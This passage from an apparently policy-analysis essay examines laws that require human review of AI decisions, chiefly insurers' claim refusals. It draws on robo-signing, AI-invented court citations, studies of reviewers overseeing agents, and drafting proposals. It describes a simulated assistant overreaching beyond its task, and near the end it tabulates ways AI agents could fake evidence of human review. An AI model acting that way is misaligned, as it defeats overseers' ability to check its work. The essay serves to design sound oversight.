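Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for the refused benefits but let them amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he let claims for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go forward because Cigna's rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. The case against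 UnitedHealth also survived because of the insurer's own statements about who decides.

In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". This is another reason to use "software" in a definition, since that is harder to deny. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and the lawyers were still questioning witnesses, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had set the trial for November 2027. No court seems to have decided yet whether a 1.2-second signature is a review.

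### Sworn statements that nobody checked

A drafter might try to prevent this by making the signer swear to having done the work. American mortgage lenders faced that requirement. In about half the states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home, which means taking it from a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender generally files an affidavit in which an employee swears that they have reviewed the account and personally know what the borrower owes. A notary must witness the signature.

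The Office of Inspector General at HUD, the federal housing department, examined five large mortgage companies in *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012). At all five, human employees routinely swore to personal knowledge they did not have, without looking at the records. This practice became known as robo-signing.

A team leader at Ally Financial testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month. At 400 in an eight-hour day, he had 72 seconds for each. At Wells Fargo, employees signed hundreds a day, and most checked only that their own names were typed correctly. Some were given the title of vice president only so that they could sign. Notaries at three of the companies routinely notarised signatures they had not witnessed. In a separate memorandum on Wells Fargo, the HUD Office of Inspector General (2012) sampled 21 loans and found that nobody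 had verified the facts in any of their affidavits.

In its performance reviews, Bank of America expected staff to process as many as 50 documents an hour, according to National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans*. That is also 72 seconds each. Like Cigna, the bank measured its signers' speed.

ProPublica collected the testimony that started the scandal. A Chase employee admitted that she did not know the facts herself, but said she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". An employee of OneWest Bank spent no more than 30 seconds on each document and relied on an outside contractor to check the contents. Both had delegated the checking that they swore they had done themselves. A physician who trusts an AI agent's reading of the file could give the same kind of answer, citing the software instead of staff.

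The auditors found that Bank of America and Chase had stated some debts that were unsupported or miscalculated, so at least some mistakes got past the signers. The banks said that the paperwork was flawed but that nobody had lost a home unfairly, and the auditors' findings don't settle whether that was true.

In February 2012 the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion settlement with the five companies. It required people who sign affidavits to have personal knowledge based on their own review of the evidence, which the affidavits had already claimed they had. The settlement also required training and supervision and appointed a monitor. These measures seem more likely to have made a difference than the personal knowledge requirement.

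This gives drafters reason to expect less from a certified signature. Stating what the signature means makes a false signature easier to punish and gives lawyers something to question the signer about, which is how robo-signing came to light. But it does little to make signers read the documents when their employer wants 50 signed an hour.

### Lawyers who signed invented cases

Court filings are a better test in one respect, because anybody can look up whether a cited case exists. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), whose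 job included checking the filing.

The number of cases rose quickly and has started to fall. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 decisions in the database, about 90 percent of them from that year. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth through late November. The latest figures may rise as more decisions are found.

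Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If that is right, lawyers may be signing as carelessly as before, but the drafts contain fewer invented cases. Pfefferkorn had noted in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training for lawyers.

Charlotin also thinks hallucinations are not a major problem, "all things considered". The database can't confirm or refute this, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many false citations they caught before filing. Two thousand failures would be a low rate for millions of filings but a very high one for ten thousand.

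An invented case is also one of the easiest mistakes to catch, because a free search tool will show that it doesn't exist. Hicks describes recent tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. It takes a careful reader to notice that a real case doesn't support the argument, and a lawyer who knows the client to notice a needless concession. As invented cases disappear, the remaining mistakes will be the ones a hurried signer is least likely to notice.

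The required human may also receive the work too late to do anything about it. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over invented authorities in one brief. The judge fined only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, accepted responsibility for the brief's errors but said he had received it at the last minute.

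### Experiments with people who check AI agents

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In another two it failed an automatic check, with a comment that pointed out the fault. In the last two the code had a "silent" defect: it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

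Participants readily found the faults that the check exposed, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the work is sound.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the defect, so the gap doesn't show that reviewing more slowly would have caught more. Successful reviewers also spent a larger share of their time not typing, about 62 percent against 43 percent, perhaps because they were reading. Typing speed did not distinguish the successes from the misses, so an employer could not have used it to measure diligence.

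Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners 17 percent, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The gap between the groups gives some support to rules that require a licensed professional, but even the advanced programmers failed to fix about four defects in ten.

More worryingly, after a visible failure, participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it was in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that one good result may be enough to make a reviewer relax, and a physician reviewing a queue of mostly sound refusals would see good results all day.

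#### Approving actions one at a time

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

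One group had to approve or deny every action, which is about as much human involvement as a rule can require. They blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach and spent about 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or roughly eight seconds each.

Another group first wrote standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that the system asked them about. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on each action individually. Every group reported a high degree of control.

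Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Among people asked to approve each action, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which most travellers would probably welcome, while only 21 percent let it announce the trip publicly. The study also involved no real money or messages. It shows that people often approve things they didn't ask for, but not whether they were inattentive or had changed their minds.

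#### Explanations, time pressure and accountability

Better explanations from the agent may not make human review more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested this in three user studies. People who saw a log of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. In the insurance example, a clearer summary might mainly help the physician sign off faster.

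Rosbach and colleagues' *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) tested whether time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice over better evidence. The researchers asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice helped overall, but in 7 percent of cases wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The study was small, and its experts examined the evidence themselves, which Cigna's doctors reportedly did not.

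The best-known evidence on accountability comes from *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a simulated flight task that they would have to answer for their accuracy or for their overall performance. Those participants made fewer of the errors that come from trusting automation. The effect presumably depends on what people have to answer for, since Cigna's doctors and the mortgage signers were also accountable, but for their speed.

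### The argument that oversight rules make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them. He also concluded that the policies legitimise flawed tools by assuming that people can do it. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm, point to the human who reviews it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review of both before they adopt it.

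Later experiments mostly support the first half of the argument. Cigna's refusal letters illustrate the second half, because a doctor's signature on them made a list look like a medical opinion.

One reply is that poor checking can still be worth having. Michigan's fraud accusations were wrong far less often when a human had reviewed them, and fixing 39 percent of silent defects is better than fixing none. If the organisation will use the software regardless, taking the human out only loses those corrections.

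A second reply is that a human who misses most of an agent's mistakes may still serve another purpose, such as hearing a patient's objections, though a rule that requires only "review" doesn't ensure that the human will do so.

Green's argument seems strongest against rules that remove another protection when a human is involved. For example, a company that adds a reviewer can claim that Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies. The insurance rule adds a physician to refusals that the insurer would otherwise issue by software, and it removes no protection in exchange. If the physician's review is useless, the patient is about as well off as before, except that the letter they get is misleading, so its wording still matters.

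Asking for evidence in advance also seems right, and an insurance regulator could do it without a public vote. The regulator could plant wrong refusals in the queue and count how many the physicians catch, much as in the programming experiment.

### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

Everything so far assumes that a more attentive human would improve the result. If the AI is right more often than its reviewer, more attention may make the result worse, because the reviewer will overturn good decisions as well as bad ones.

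Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, humans and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to do better when the human was the stronger partner and worse when the AI was. In one experiment, people sorted pictures of birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In another, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

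The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and they mostly tested single judgments rather than long pieces of work by an agent. In a third group in Yan's more recent study, an AI model screened the assistant's 18 actions and referred ten to the human. Those ten were all seven overreaching actions and three of the 11 that the task required. People then approved 46 percent of the overreach. If the model had refused the ten actions instead of referring them, it would have stopped all the overreach but also blocked the three necessary actions. The humans were better than the model at letting necessary actions through and worse at stopping unnecessary ones.

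Simple arithmetic shows how demanding the condition becomes. Let *a* be the share of the AI's proposed refusals that are correct, *c* the share of wrong ones that the physician catches, and *f* the share of correct ones that the physician mistakenly reverses. Review reduces the total number of errors only if (1 − *a*) × *c* is greater than *a* × *f*. Suppose the physician catches 40 percent of the wrong refusals, about the rate for silent defects in the programming experiment:

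| Correct refusals per 1,000 proposed | Wrong refusals caught | Correct refusals the physician may reverse before review adds errors overall |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 80 | 10 percent |
| 900 | 40 | 4.4 percent |
| 950 | 20 | 2.1 percent |
| 990 | 4 | 0.4 percent |

If an AI is right 99 percent of the time, a physician who mistakenly reverses one in 200 of its correct refusals does more harm than good by this count. Few people are that reliable, and AI systems are improving quickly.

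There are two partial answers to this. First, the errors aren't equally bad, because a wrongful refusal can harm a patient's health, while a mistaken approval costs the insurer money. If a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad, the physician can reverse up to ten correct refusals for each wrongful one before the review does net harm. Second, if a rule reserves only refusals for the physician, an override can only help the patient, though other policyholders eventually pay for it. Hiring has no such safe direction, because choosing one applicant means rejecting another.

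The second is to ask what the AI is accurate about. PxDx probably matched claims to Cigna's list almost perfectly, but it still rejected a vitamin D test that an independent doctor thought necessary. An insurer that measures its agent against its own coverage criteria can report 99 percent accuracy even if the criteria are wrong. A physician who sees only the agent's summary has no information that the software lacks, but one who examines the patient's records or calls the patient's doctor may have some, and can then improve on the software's decisions even if the physician is less accurate on average.

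Catching errors is no longer a good reason to require a human once the AI is clearly better by a fair measure and the human has no information the AI lacks. A legislature that gives accuracy as its only reason should expect insurers to present test results and ask for repeal, and repeal might be justified.

Requiring a human signature still protects jobs even if it doesn't make the work more accurate. It also still slows the process down, as long as the human has to take each case separately. If each refusal costs an insurer a few hundred dollars to issue, the insurer has some reason not to refuse lightly, even if the physician who signs never changes a decision.

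Dignity is still a reason to require a human where the patient can put their case to one who listens. The requirement may then cause extra mistakes, which a legislature can decide to accept but should admit to. The need to give patients reasons is a weaker reason to require a human, because a physician who defers to a better machine can read out its explanation but can't honestly present it as their own reasoning.

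Answering for the result is the most awkward of a signature's purposes. A physician who wrongly overrides a more accurate AI will look reckless, while one who wrongly agrees with it has an excuse. The physician's safest course is therefore to approve everything, which means taking the blame for the machine's decisions. An insurer can answer for those decisions at least as well, and it can afford the damages.

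## Setting the conditions of a valid sign-off

A physician whose safest course is to approve everything will keep doing so unless the rule changes the conditions for signing. A rule can require that the signer be competent to judge the matter, see the underlying record, have enough time, have the authority to refuse, and suffer no penalty for refusing. Recent laws often cover competence, access and authority but mostly leave out time and protection from penalties, which probably cost an organisation the most.

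### What four laws count as adequate involvement

The UK has the shortest test. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The phrase "in the taking of the decision" is useful because it means that someone who only hears an appeal afterwards doesn't count as involved. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but the law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises companies to watch for regulations that define the word "meaningful".

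Most of the detail comes from guidance. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has advised that reviewers should weigh the recommendation against all the available data and have the authority and competence to go against it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London councils, adds that review should be "timely". That presumably means soon enough to affect the outcome, which is different from giving the reviewer enough time.

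California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, set three tests for a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, must analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and must have "authority to make or change the decision". As ZwillGen explains, the regulations exclude systems whose outputs get meaningful human review from their definition of automated decision technology. A business whose reviewer meets the tests therefore falls outside the rules, and the business itself makes the first judgment about whether its reviewer meets them.

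The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, whose duties also begin in January 2027, has the fullest definition. "Meaningful human review" means review by an individual who has authority to "approve, modify, or override" the decision and who:

- considers "relevant, available primary evidence";
- has training in how to conduct the review;
- "does not default to the system output";
- has enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it, short of trade secrets.

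"Primary evidence" is the best phrase in the definition, because it excludes an agent's summary of a medical record. The word "available" weakens it, since a scan isn't available if the insurer never asked the patient's doctor for it. The ban on defaulting to the output is hard to enforce, because agreeing with the software doesn't prove carelessness. The *AMPLIFY Act*, a draft citizens' initiative in Colorado, has the same problem. It would disqualify a reviewer who "merely rubber-stamps an automated output".

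Colorado's review also comes only after a bad outcome. The person has to request it, and the company must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An insurer could argue that having a physician reconsider a $90 refusal is never commercially reasonable. Unlike California, Colorado doesn't exempt decisions just because a human reviewed them. But ZwillGen thinks a company whose staff independently review every output might argue that the software did not "materially influence" the result.

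Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly regulates how developers design high-risk systems. These systems must let their overseers understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias and "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

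Article 14 makes oversight possible but rarely requires anyone to exercise it in a given case. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it. The list of high-risk uses includes pricing health insurance and deciding who gets public benefits, but doesn't clearly cover a private insurer's refusal of a claim.

| Condition | UK Act | California privacy regulations | Colorado SB 26-189 | EU AI Act |
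|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Left to guidance | Must know how to interpret the output | Training in the review | Competence and training |
| Access to the record | Left to guidance | Other relevant information | Primary evidence, if available | Information about the system, not the case |
| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Perhaps part of "support" |
| Authority to refuse | Left to guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
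| Protection for refusing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

These laws also don't do enough to ensure that the reviewer is competent. None of them requires the reviewer to belong to the relevant profession, and even a medical licence doesn't make an eye specialist a good judge of heart surgery. The insurance rule should require the reviewer to have experience treating the condition at issue.

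### Older limits on supervision

Professional rules have limited supervisors' workloads for decades. Medicare pays an anaesthesiologist for the "medical direction" of nurse anaesthetists only if the doctor directs no more than four cases at once. The doctor must also examine each patient beforehand, prescribe the anaesthetic plan, take part in the most demanding stages and stay available for emergencies. These are conditions of payment, so a doctor may take on a fifth case but generally earns less for each one.

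Some evidence suggests that the number of operations covered at once matters. In *JAMA Surgery*, Burns and colleagues (2022) compared more than half a million operations at 23 American hospitals. Death or serious complications followed 5.06 percent of operations when the anaesthesiologist was covering one or two on average, and 5.75 percent when covering three or four. The researchers matched similar patients, but busier doctors may have differed in other ways. The result also suggests that a cap of four is not especially safe, since the higher rate occurred among doctors working within that limit.

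Many American states limit how many technicians a pharmacist may supervise. The limits vary widely and some states have none, so there is evidently no agreed safe ratio. The evidence on workload is better. Malone and colleagues (2007) found that the risk of dispensing a potentially harmful combination of drugs rose by about 3 percent for each additional prescription a pharmacist handled per hour.

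A ratio of this kind limits the number of assistants, which works only because a human assistant can do a limited amount in a day. A rule of "no more than four AI agents per physician" would achieve nothing, because one agent can prepare as many files as fifty. The rule has to limit the number of decisions instead. SB 1159 limits the right thing, the volume of AI-assisted requests, but doesn't set a number.

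Engineers in the United States put a seal on their plans, and state rules generally let them seal only work that they did themselves or had in "responsible charge", which roughly means direct control and personal supervision. Sealing a stranger's finished drawings, known as plan stamping, is misconduct even if the drawings are perfect. Florida also requires engineers to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to leave little doubt about their proficiency.

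Regulators have enforced this most visibly after disasters. In 1981, two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people after engineers failed to properly check a change to the steel connections. Missouri revoked the licences of the engineer whose seal was on the drawings and the project engineer under him. An appeals court rejected the argument that they could leave the connections to the steel fabricator. No study seems to compare places with and without such a rule, so it is hard to know how many collapses it prevents.

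Florida's test would work well for AI agents. A regulator could pick ten refusals that a physician signed that day, give the physician the records without the agent's summary, and ask what in them supports each refusal. The regulator has to ask quickly, because a competent doctor with a week to prepare could find good answers in a file they had never opened before.

### A queue of 400 files

Suppose the insurer's agent prepares 400 proposed refusals a day and a proper review takes 12 minutes. That is 4,800 minutes, or 80 reviewer-hours. If a physician can spend six hours a day on files and costs $150 an hour, the insurer needs 14 physicians and pays $12,000 a day for the reviews, or $30 per file. The numbers are invented, but they show how much each kind of limit changes:

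| Rule | Reviewer-hours a day | Physicians needed | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, at the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna | 0.13 (8 minutes) | 1 | $20 |
| At least 12 minutes on every file | 80 | 14 | $12,000 |
| At least 5 minutes on every file | 33.3 | 6 | $5,000 |
| No more than 40 files per physician | Up to 60 | 10 | Up to $9,000 |
| A random 10 percent, at 12 minutes each | 8 | 2 | $1,200 |

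The first two rows differ by $11,980 a day, or about $3 million over 250 working days. An insurer has a financial incentive of that size to evade the rule. But $30 is not a large sum to spend before refusing somebody's treatment.

Even with 12 minutes, a physician reviewing a 400-page patient record would have only 1.8 seconds a page, and so would still depend on the agent to find the relevant pages.

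A minimum review time is the easiest limit to get around. A physician can open twelve files at once so that time counts toward all of them, or leave a file open over lunch. Software can be set to count only time spent scrolling, but another program can imitate the scrolling. A single minimum is also wrong for most files, because checking whether a policy covers cosmetic surgery takes two minutes and a complicated cancer case may take an hour. Physicians may also come to treat the minimum as the expected time.

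A daily cap is harder to fake because it only requires counting signatures. It doesn't make anybody use the time, however. A physician could approve 40 files in a minute and spend the rest of the day on other work. The insurer could also bundle several refusals into one "file", or hire physicians who each sign their full quota for three insurers. The cap should therefore count refusals and follow the physician:

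> A reviewing physician may decide no more than 30 refusals in a day, counting refusals for all insurers and contractors. Each treatment refused counts separately.

Thirty refusals at 12 minutes each fill the six hours. A regulator could adjust the number for different kinds of claim.

Sampling takes little physician time, but unlike the other two, it mainly serves to estimate the agent's error rate. Suppose 20 of the 400 refusals are wrong. A sample of 40 will contain two of them on average, and if physicians catch 40 percent of the errors they see, they will find no errors on more than two days in five. Over several months, the estimate will be fair. But sampling does very little for the other 360 patients, who get no human decision, so it can't replace a rule that a physician must decide every refusal.

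Re-examination works better as a check on the physicians. If other doctors, who don't know the first result, re-examine a random 10 percent of signed refusals, the total rises to 88 hours and $13,200. The selection has to happen after the first physician signs, because otherwise the insurer can take special care with the files it knows somebody will check.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

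A reviewer who sees the agent's conclusion first may look for reasons to agree with it. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the health care bill AB 1979 quotes the bill's author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, on a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73 to 62 percent when they had help from a systematically biased AI model. A rule can reduce this risk by requiring that the agent's recommendation stay hidden until the physician has recorded a provisional view.

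The evidence for having reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the AI's is mixed. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested both orders on 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who committed first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing first seems to make people more independent but also more stubborn, which is worthwhile when the AI is often wrong but not when it rarely is.

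For the insurance rule, it still seems worthwhile to have the physician record a provisional view before reading the agent's reasons. A physician who wrongly sticks to the view that a treatment is necessary costs the insurer some money, and the record gives a regulator some evidence of what the physician thought before seeing those reasons.

Drafters could easily miss that if only proposed refusals reach the physician, the physician knows what the agent recommended as soon as the file arrives. To prevent this, the insurer would have to mix in files that the agent approved. Adding 80 approvals to the 400 refusals takes another 16 hours and costs $2,400 a day. The approvals should stand whatever the physician thinks of them, because otherwise the exercise would create new refusals.

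### Planting known errors

For decades, airports have tested screeners with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener reports it. An insurer or its regulator could similarly test physicians by planting wrong refusals in the queue.

Planting wrong refusals in the queue may improve the reviews as well as measure them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If claims review works the same way, physicians will miss a larger share of the agent's errors as the agent makes fewer of them. In a queue where four of 400 refusals are wrong, planting 16 more raises the share of errors from 1 percent to nearly 5 and adds 3.2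 reviewer-hours.

Within a week or so, planted errors also show how well the insurer's physicians perform as a group, but identifying an individual who performs badly takes much longer. With 16 planted errors a day among 14 physicians, each sees about 50 in nine weeks. A physician who catches 20 of those 50 could have a true catch rate anywhere from roughly 28 to 54 percent, so dismissing someone over one bad week would be unfair.

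The test has several weak points:

- An insurer that writes its own errors will be tempted to make them obvious. Real refusals that an outside reviewer later overturned are better material.
- Physicians may learn to recognise the planted files, for example if they all have the same date or never mention a real hospital.
- A physician who reverses everything catches every planted error. The test has to include refusals that are known to be right, and count how many of those the physician reverses.
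- The software must remove planted files before any letter goes out.

The rule should also set the consequences of a poor result. A sensible first step is to lower the daily cap. If the physicians as a group miss most of the errors, the insurer shouldn't be able to rely on their signatures for that kind of claim.

### Reviewing with a second agent

Physicians facing 30 files a day will want AI help with the review itself, but none of the four laws mentions such help. Colorado's definition requires the individual to "consider" the primary evidence, which probably rules out a reviewer who reads only a second agent's opinion of it. That reviewer could more easily satisfy the Californian regulations, since the opinion is arguably "other information". SB 947's duty to corroborate a dismissal could be met in a similar way.

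A physician who uses a second agent to check the first still counts as reviewing if the second agent points to the relevant evidence, say on page 212, and the physician reads that page. If the second agent only reports that the first was right and the physician accepts that, the physician has signed off on the agents' agreement without reviewing the evidence.

Agreement between two agents is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Using a model from another company presumably helps somewhat, but not when both agents work from a file with a missing scan.

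A ban on second agents would be a mistake, because they will often notice things that a tired physician doesn't. It is better to let them argue against the refusal. An agent with instructions to find the strongest evidence for the patient gives the physician something to read and weigh, and its silence should count for nothing:

> The physician may use software to find evidence but must read that evidence in the original record. Agreement between software systems does not count as review.

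### Protection for saying no

The authority to refuse a sign-off does little good if the person who holds it expects to be fired for using it. California considered this problem in 2026 but passed only half of the solution.

AB 1979, which the governor signed on 30 September, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use AI to inform patient care. According to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)*, they must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise" independent judgment. The law also bars AI from independently performing functions legally reserved for licence holders, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

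The April version of the bill, which the Medical Board of California analysed in May, was stricter. It barred clinical decisions that rested solely on the software's output, and it required the provider to ensure that a professional actually exercised independent judgment when approving a decision based on that output. Requiring only the ability to exercise judgment is weaker, because a doctor who has an override button but never presses it still has that ability.

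Still, the new wording could be useful. It puts the duty on the employer and makes the doctor's circumstances relevant, so a regulator could reasonably find that a doctor with 30 seconds per patient has lost the ability. But the Act doesn't define "reasonable steps", and its list of providers doesn't include insurers.

AB 2575 would have protected the doctor or nurse who disagreed. The version of 18 June, in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), had two main protections:

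- An employer could not retaliate against a worker providing direct patient care "based solely on" their override of, or reliance on, the software's output. The worker could complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law.
- A company that developed, chose or deployed the software could not escape liability by arguing that the worker's failure to override it was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that breaks the link between the company's conduct and the harm. It could still argue that the worker shared the blame.

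National Nurses United, the union behind the bill, wanted to stop companies from scapegoating whoever had used the tool. The California Hospital Association's *AI Issue Marks Final Push of Legislative Session* replied that the bill would create "a protected class of health care workers". The association's spokesman told Capitol Weekly that a clinician who overrode the software and harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions".

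The objection goes too far, because the bill expressly preserved the duty to meet the standard of care. But it does identify a real problem, since when a hospital disciplines a nurse after a bad override, it is hard to tell whether the nurse is being punished for disagreeing or for being wrong. The word "solely" would also have given employers an easy defense, because they can nearly always find a second reason.

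The governor vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. According to Nonalgorithmic, he objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards, which are beyond that office's expertise. His message did not discuss the limit on the superseding-cause defence, so his position on it is not publicly known. He signed seven of the labour movement's nine AI bills, according to Johnson (2026) in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*.

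A drafter can answer the veto's objection, which is about who decides, by sending clinical questions to the medical board. The hospitals' objection is also much weaker for insurance reviews, where an override only allows the treatment that the patient's own doctor ordered. That treatment may occasionally be harmful, but the treating doctor remains responsible for it.

Dismissal is not the only pressure. Cigna's scorecards ranked doctors by speed without anyone having to threaten them. Khan notes that an early version of another Californian bill, SB 1011 on critical infrastructure, would have prohibited performance metrics that may press workers into accepting an AI model's recommendations. A later version dropped this. The insurance rule should include it, and should protect contractors as well as employees, since an insurer can simply stop sending files to a freelance physician who reverses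 too many:

> An insurer may not dismiss or discipline a reviewing physician, or give the physician less pay or work, because the physician disagreed with software or took the time a file required. It may not rank physicians by speed or by how often they agree with software. If it acts against a physician within a year after the physician disagreed with software, it must prove that the disagreement played no part. The medical board decides any question about the quality of the physician's judgment.

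"Played no part" replaces "solely". This wording will sometimes protect a physician who deserved to be dismissed, but the insurer can still take evidence of bad judgment to the board.

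## Records, penalties and the validity of the act

A patient who gets a refusal letter can't tell whether the physician spent twelve minutes on the file or one second. The rule therefore has to require records that let an outsider detect a breach, and make breaches cost the insurer more than they save.

### Evidence that a person decided

Uber lost to three of the four drivers in a 2023 Amsterdam case. It relied on its two-person reviews but, according to BDK Advokati's law firm note *Uber judgment*, lost to those three because it could not explain how the reviewers had influenced the outcome. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened in that driver's case.

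The interview was good evidence because somebody outside Uber had taken part and could have denied it. Records that an organisation makes by itself are weaker, and AI agents make many of them easy to fake:

| Record | What it suggests | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Time on file | The physician had a chance to read it | Leave the file open, or have software scroll through it |
| Documents opened | The physician looked beyond the summary | Have software open every page |
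| Changes to the agent's draft | The physician disagreed with something | Have the agent plant small slips to correct |
| Reasons in the physician's own words | The physician understood the case | Have an agent imitate the physician's style |
| Share of proposed refusals signed | Whether review ever changes the result | Reverse a few cheap claims |
| Signatures compared with paid hours | Whether the reviews were possible at all | Falsify the payroll too |
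| A call to the patient's doctor | The physician looked for evidence outside the file | Have an AI voice agent make the call |

An agent signed in under the physician's account can produce the first four without a human. The rule should keep agents out of that account and require a physical security key for each sign-off, although a physician can still lend the key to an assistant. The other three are harder to fake because reversing a claim costs money, payroll records have to match tax filings, and the patient's doctor may remember a strange call.

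An accurate tool also produces a high agreement rate, so the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) paired agreement with a second sign in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system's output and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed it. An employer's belief that humans make the decisions is weak evidence that they do. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers using automated recruitment tools thought humans were making the decisions, but the evidence suggested otherwise.

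An insurer could also alter its records after a complaint. To guard against this, the regulator can require a daily hash of the log, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. The hash exposes later edits, but not entries that were false from the start.

### Why the record has to exist at the time

Since the 1941 *Morgan* ruling, American courts have rarely let anyone question officials about how they reached a decision, so challengers depend on documents. In 2018 the Supreme Court stopped challengers from questioning the Secretary of Commerce under oath about his decision to add a citizenship question to the census. In 2019 it still sent the decision back because the official reason appeared contrived. Emails and other documents showed that he had wanted the question well before his department obtained that reason.

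A patient's lawyer can question an insurer's physician but may not learn much. A physician who signs 30 refusals a day signs about 7,500 a year and won't remember one from three years ago. They will probably say that they always read the patient's records, and nobody can check that without a log made at the time.

### Who has to prove it

SB 947 makes the employer prove that it complied, once someone shows that it used an automated system. The insurance rule can go further and attach a consequence to a missing record:

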